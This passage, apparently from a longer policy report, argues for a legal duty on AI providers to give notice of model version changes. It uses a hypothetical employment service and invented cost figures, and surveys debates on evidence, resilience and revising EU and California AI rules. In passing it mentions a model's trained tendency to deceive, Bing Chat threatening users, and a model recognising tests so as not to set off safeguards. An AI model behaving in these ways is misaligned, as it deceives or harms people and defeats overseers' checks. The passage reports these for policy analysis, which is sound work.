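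If current policy stayed the same, the government would still intervene in releases. ARI (2026) complained in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria.

### Why regulate the use

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, doubt that any single set of detailed rules could work for general-purpose AI, because it has so many uses. Governments don't apply one standard even to knives, which have far fewer. Coglianese and Crum point out that airports ban knives from cabins, while hospitals count them after surgery. They favour *management-based regulation* for users as well as developers, which requires each organisation to find and control its own risks. The employment service's change plan is a small example.

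Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) give a more technical reason for regulating the use in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*. The same model can score job applicants, draft contracts and write children's stories, and those uses share little beyond technical features such as training compute. A rule based on such features covers every use, but the features are a poor guide to the harm in any of them. Regulators of employment, credit and housing, by contrast, have years of experience with automated decisions. In December 2024, a bipartisan task force of the House of Representatives also favoured rules for particular sectors and uses, according to Center Forward (2026).

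A regulator that oversees how a model is used does not need to track changes to the model itself. For example, an employment regulator that requires equal treatment of foreign diplomas can test a service with pairs of applications that differ only in where the diploma was earned. If the gap in how the service treats them grows too large, the service fails the test, whether the provider changed the weights, a classifier or nothing at all.

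Ball and Ramakrishnan object to regulating use because a user can't find or repair a fault that arose in training, such as a tendency to deceive. They also think use rules can burden far more people. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to a job. On their reading, an employer might have needed one to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees it. That is mainly a drafting fault, which a law could avoid by covering only systems that score, rank or reject applicants. Their first objection is harder to answer, and regulating use through bodies such as an employment regulator also wouldn't stop a cyberattack.

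### The service that can't see the change

The employment service is the best candidate for use-based regulation, and it also shows the limits of that approach. Only the service can measure how a kinder version of the model affects its applicants, but it did not make the change and may not know about it. A rule that covered only use would make the service solely responsible, even though the provider knew when and why the model changed.

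The effect of an unannounced change is easy to estimate. In the earlier test, the new snapshot cut the number of full readings by 50 in 2,000, or 2.5%. Suppose the service handles 9,000 applications a month and the provider moves the alias just after a monthly test. By the next test, about 225 fewer applicants will have had a full reading. If the provider announces the change on the day and the service retests that night, the number falls to seven or eight. With advance notice and a fixed snapshot, no applicants lose a full reading because of the change.

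A legal *notice duty* would achieve a lot for little money. Providers would have to tell their business customers what they were changing and when, but would not have to predict the effect on each customer. The duty should also apply to cloud hosts, since many deployers never deal with the provider.

Keeping the old version running during the tests is a matter for the contract. The length of the notice should follow from the service's own obligations. Its change plan requires it to send test results to its regulator ten working days before a switch. If testing takes five more, the provider has to give at least 15, and 20 would allow for one failed test. A public buyer could put terms like these, which are illustrative, into its tender:

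| Event | Provider or host | Employment service |
|---|---|---|
| New snapshot or retirement | Gives 20 working days' notice and keeps the old snapshot running meanwhile | Tests the new version and sends the results to its regulator |
| Change to a classifier, the routing or the numerical precision | Gives five working days' notice and names the part | Reruns the 2,000 applications |
| Urgent security repair | Makes it at once and announces it the same day | Has staff read low-scoring applications until the tests pass |
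| Fault that comes to light later | Identifies the affected requests | Rereads those applications and corrects the results |

The third row matters because a provider would be right to refuse a contract that made it wait 20 days to close a dangerous bypass. The last row divides the work sensibly because the provider has the routing records and the service knows which person each request concerned. Neither party should be able to use the contract to escape its duties to applicants, who never signed it. The service should remain answerable to them, and it should be able to recover its costs from the provider if the provider broke a promise.

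One employment service has little power to win such terms. A hundred of them buying together would have more, and so would a finance ministry that put the same clause into every public contract for AI. The provider might charge extra to keep old snapshots running, but the government would then know the price and could decide whether stability in hiring is worth paying for. Public contracts can also weaken oversight. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body, so a badly written federal contract could displace a state safety duty.

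Procurement terms would not protect job applicants at a private retailer that uses the same model. A small retailer has to accept the provider's standard contract, and is less likely than a public service to have kept 2,000 old applications for testing. To protect its applicants, the law has to include the notice duty, and the employment regulator may also have to supply a shared test set.

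## Acting on incomplete evidence and keeping rules current

The case for a notice duty rests so far on a hypothetical employment service and some arithmetic. There is very little field evidence that such a duty protects applicants, as there is for most rules on generative AI.

AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Bengio and colleagues call this the *evidence dilemma*. A government that acts early may entrench a rule that doesn't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI emphasises the danger of waiting, but an account of both risks is more useful to a legislator because early mistakes also do harm. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024) described the same choice two years earlier, and added that most of the expertise needed to make it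 is in private companies.

Frequent version changes make the dilemma worse, because waiting for evidence helps only if the results still apply when they arrive. Facchini lost access to three of four models within a year, so a two-year study of how such models treat job applicants could easily finish after the models had been withdrawn. Findings about things that outlast a version, such as a bias that recurs in every model or the habits of the staff who use them, stay useful for longer.

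### What nobody has measured

Data on harm in ordinary use are scarce. Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases of AI-assisted fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are. The public AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it mostly collects what journalists notice. It misses cases like that of an applicant whose application isn't read in full because her score fell by four points, since she doesn't know this happened and no newspaper will report it.

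Compulsory incident reports should help, but LawAI, a legal research institute, warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the EU's reporting duty has important limits and that serious cases may go unreported. Even complete reports would be hard to interpret without figures on how much a model is used. Fifty complaints are much more alarming if a model has scored 10,000 applications than if it has scored ten million.

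There is also little evidence on whether safeguards work outside the laboratory. Anthropic reported a success rate of over 99% for Fable 5's new classifier, but that figure doesn't measure how many attackers gave up, found another bypass or moved to an open model.

Comparisons of places with and without a rule may be the hardest evidence to get. California's SB 53 is in force and New York's RAISE Act is not yet, but comparing the two states may not show SB 53's effect because OpenAI and Anthropic sell the same models in both. If SB 53 has made these companies more careful, New Yorkers have benefited too.

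Rules for deployers are easier to compare. A ministry with 100 employment services could randomly choose 50 to retest their model after every change, and require the other 50 to do the same six months later. Suppose a harmful change goes unnoticed for more than a month at 30% of services without the rule and at 10% with it. By the formula used earlier to compare two versions of a model, the ministry would need about 59 services in each group. A hundred services are slightly too few, but the ministry would still learn more than it knows now. It would have to test the models in both groups itself, since services without the duty wouldn't know what they had missed.

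### How much proof to ask for

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors wrote that if a policy is "highly committal", the risks behind it should meet "a high evidentiary standard". This is attractive because a regulator that had fined OpenAI for a silent update on the basis of Liu's eight zeros would probably have punished the wrong company. Bommasani's group also wants governments to look at *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines.

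Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the evidence reaching governments is a biased sample, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. Harms that are hard to measure get less study, and a long run without accidents can mislead, as when the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it. Companies facing regulation also benefit from calls for more research, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

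Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of rule. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while *process* rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models or report incidents. Thin evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, which helps produce the missing evidence. Without such a rule, companies may not even write the evidence down, since lawyers commonly warn them that a memo about a danger can lose a court case. Casper and colleagues list 15 suitable process measures. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, only the EU had enacted duties to report incidents and to monitor models after release. California has since required incident reports under SB 53, which is largely a process law.

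Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering a model "practically negligible". That is fair for one registration, but much less so for a full risk report on every version from a company that releases four models in a month. A company can also fill in every form and reveal almost nothing. Before requiring such reports, a regulator should be able to name the decision each one would inform.

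The two sides have moved closer together. In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group wrote that policymakers should act even while evidence is limited. They proposed more testing before release, wider disclosure, monitoring after release and legal protection for outside researchers, much of which is also on Casper and colleagues' list. Casper and colleagues had complained that the 2024 article left out five authors' ties to companies, and the 2025 statement lists such ties. It is still hard to decide whether limited evidence justifies a substantive restriction, such as suspending a model.

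### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan, who signed both statements, and Sayash Kapoor are wary of such restrictions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that governments should invest in resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They think experts' views of AI differ so much that more research is unlikely to bring full agreement, so governments should prefer measures that help whichever view turns out to be right. Examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better defences for likely targets. In their view, limiting who may have powerful AI is not such a measure, because it concentrates power in a few companies and fails as soon as somebody outside the limits builds an equivalent model.

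Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, gives three signs that an intervention is extraordinary: it acts on harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, it burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal procedure. The more signs an intervention shows, the stronger its justification should be. On the public evidence, the suspension of Fable 5 showed all three. At the employment service, resilience means stored applications, a second approved model and staff who have time to reread letters. Those precautions work whether the fault lies in the model's weights, a classifier or the service's own prompt.

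The essay replies to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is different from earlier technologies because it can gain dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect. He concludes that governments may have to stop companies from selling some products. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a forum post, adds that a gradual start doesn't show that later effects will be gradual.

A more practical difficulty is that resilience needs many public bodies to spend money and cooperate, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government has a poor record of both. They estimate that restrictions can keep a dangerous ability out of general reach for a few months at most. Their essay accepts that this delay may help in the short run, but the time is wasted if nobody pays to repair the software in places such as hospitals.

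### A decision with invented numbers

Suppose a government is considering a rule against a harm that may never come. All the figures here are invented. If the harm was never coming, the rule wastes 10 units. If it was coming and there is no rule, the damage is 100. With *p* as the chance that the harm is coming, the expected costs are:

`with the rule: 10 × (1 − p)`

`without the rule: 100 × p`

The two are equal when *p* is 10/110, or 9.1%, and above that threshold the rule has the lower expected loss. If the government can easily undo the rule, so that a needless one causes a loss of only 2, the threshold falls to 2/102, or 2.0%. A government can therefore act on much weaker evidence when its decision is easy to reverse. A notice duty probably is, but a ban that drives a company out of the country is not.

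This calculation assumes that the rule always prevents the harm, which few rules do. The next table relaxes that assumption.

| Chance that the rule prevents the harm | Line if a needless rule costs 10 | Line if it costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.1% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 50% | 16.7% |

A cheap rule that seldom works can need stronger evidence to justify it than an expensive rule that always works (a threshold of 16.7% against 9.1%). "It can't hurt" is therefore a weak argument for a reporting duty that nobody expects to change anything.

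The model also leaves out the option of studying the question first. Suppose the harm would build up evenly over ten years, and a one-year study would settle whether it is real. The expected loss from waiting for the study is 10 × *p*, and the expensive rule is worth adopting at once only if *p* is above 50%. For the cheap rule, the threshold is 16.7%. This is the strongest argument for waiting, but it depends on the study giving an answer that still holds. If the AI model changes twice during the year, the government may have delayed the rule and learned little. The example also doesn't fit a single catastrophe, which could happen before the study ends.

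Narayanan and Kapoor would object to relying on an estimate of *p*. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but serious AI risks have no comparable record, and forecasters' estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. If one adviser says 1% and another says 20%, both the 9.1% and 2.0% thresholds fall between their estimates, so the calculation can't settle the matter, though it can still show what each side has to believe. Someone who opposes a fully effective rule with a needless cost of 2 must think the chance of harm is below 2%, and a minister can ask for their reasons.

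Adding up units also hides who bears them. A provider might bear the 10 and job applicants the 100. A rule can also do damage, for example by delaying the repair of a fault. And the figure of 2 is realistic only if somebody repeals the rule when it turns out to be unnecessary. LawAI argues more broadly that governments should keep their options open, on the assumption that AI could transform society within ten years in ways nobody can now predict. For rules, that means deciding at the start who can change them and how.

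### Five ways to revise a rule

| Method | How it works | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated power | The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law | The threshold is still the original 10^25 FLOP |
| Scheduled review | A California department recommends every year whether to update SB 53's main definitions | None yet, as the first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027 |
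| Code of practice | Companies sign detailed commitments that are easier to rewrite than a law | More than two dozen companies had signed the EU's code by December 2025 |
| Expiry date | A rule or power ends on a set day unless somebody renews it | The Commission's delegated powers have one, but apparently no major AI law ends its duties on companies this way |
| If-then commitment | A test result brings in safeguards chosen beforehand | Several developers added safeguards in 2025 |

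Using the Commission's power is quicker than passing legislation but still slow compared with AI development. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives either institution three months to block a change and lets it extend that period by another three. On METR's latest trend, AI systems' time horizons would roughly double or triple in that time. The Commission also needs time to draft the change first.

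California's review is weaker, because the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes and the legislature has to pass them. The review covers the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not "substantially modified", the undefined term most relevant to version changes.

Codes of practice are easy to change partly because they have little legal force. In July the EU's lawmakers removed the Commission's power to use a formal legal act to approve codes for general-purpose models. They reasoned that such codes have "limited legal effect" and that signing one doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act. A provider can still rely on a code to show that it complies if the authorities have judged the code adequate.

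The important choice in setting an expiry date is what happens if nobody acts. The Commission received its power over the threshold for five years from August 2024, and the power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Automatic renewal favours a rule's supporters, whereas opponents can end a rule that lapses by default just by stalling. A new notice duty could reasonably lapse after three years unless an evaluation showed that it had helped, but it would be reckless to let a ban on discrimination lapse in the same way.

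If-then commitments come closest to resolving the evidence dilemma, because people who disagree about when a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. According to Bengio and colleagues, some developers strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that a new model would help novices make biological weapons. A commitment to strengthen safeguards whenever tests cannot rule out a danger makes the developer, rather than the public, bear the consequences of uncertainty.

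But companies write these commitments themselves, and their terms differ. At the end of 2025, a "High" risk meant that OpenAI would add safeguards and security controls, while Meta would not release the model. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and so never set off the trigger. The employment service's rollback rule is also an if-then commitment, with the advantage that its regulator has approved the pass marks and sees every result.

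### What it cost the EU to change its timetable

Rules that are easily changed can be hard to plan for. The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards explaining how to comply and some of the national enforcement authorities were late. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposed making the start date depend on the standards being ready. Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Omnibus Talks Lock in Fixed Deadlines* reports that Parliament and the Council rejected this in favour of fixed dates.

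Negotiators reached a deal in May, which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* describes as a way to ensure the standards would be in place first. The amendments appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), and took effect three days later, six days before the old deadline. The duties for hiring tools now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028. The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models still began on schedule.

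For eight months, a company selling a hiring tool had to either prepare for a deadline that would probably move or bet on a delay. A company that prepared on time paid early for work its competitors could postpone. Next time, more companies may bet on a delay, which would make one more likely. The Commission's conditional date would have matched the rules better to the standards, but it would have left companies even less sure when to be ready. The fixed dates are clearer, but if the standards are late again, lawmakers will have to amend the Act a second time or enforce duties that nobody has fully explained.

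The delay also harms applicants. An employment service that handles 9,000 applications a month will score about 144,000 during the extra 16 months, although laws on discrimination and data protection still apply to it. Some systems get even longer, because the grace period for existing systems also covers new copies of any hiring tool first sold before December 2027. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private retailer with an unchanged tool has no final deadline.

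Still, there was a good reason for the delay. If a company must prove its tool is accurate and robust but has no standard for either, it may produce extensive documentation without protecting anyone.

Reopening a law also lets people argue about its other parts. The Act had required organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. After businesses and other stakeholders called this a burden, lawmakers reduced it to a duty to support staff in learning. That may have been sensible, since a small shop hardly needs the same training as a bank. But large companies, unlike rejected job applicants, can afford specialists to follow every revision. Publishing all submissions and funding groups that represent applicants would reduce this imbalance but slow the revision.

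The same amendments show that a revision can make a law stricter. Since 2 December 2026, they have banned AI systems that produce sexual images of children or intimate images of people without their consent. The original Act did not specifically ban such systems, and their spread gave lawmakers evidence they had lacked when they wrote it.

Lawmakers could have lost less by postponing only the duties that depended on the missing standards. An employer can log which snapshot scored an application, or keep a set of old applications for testing, without a European standard. If those two duties had started in August 2026, regulators would have had 16 months of records from real hiring systems by the time the rest of the rules began.
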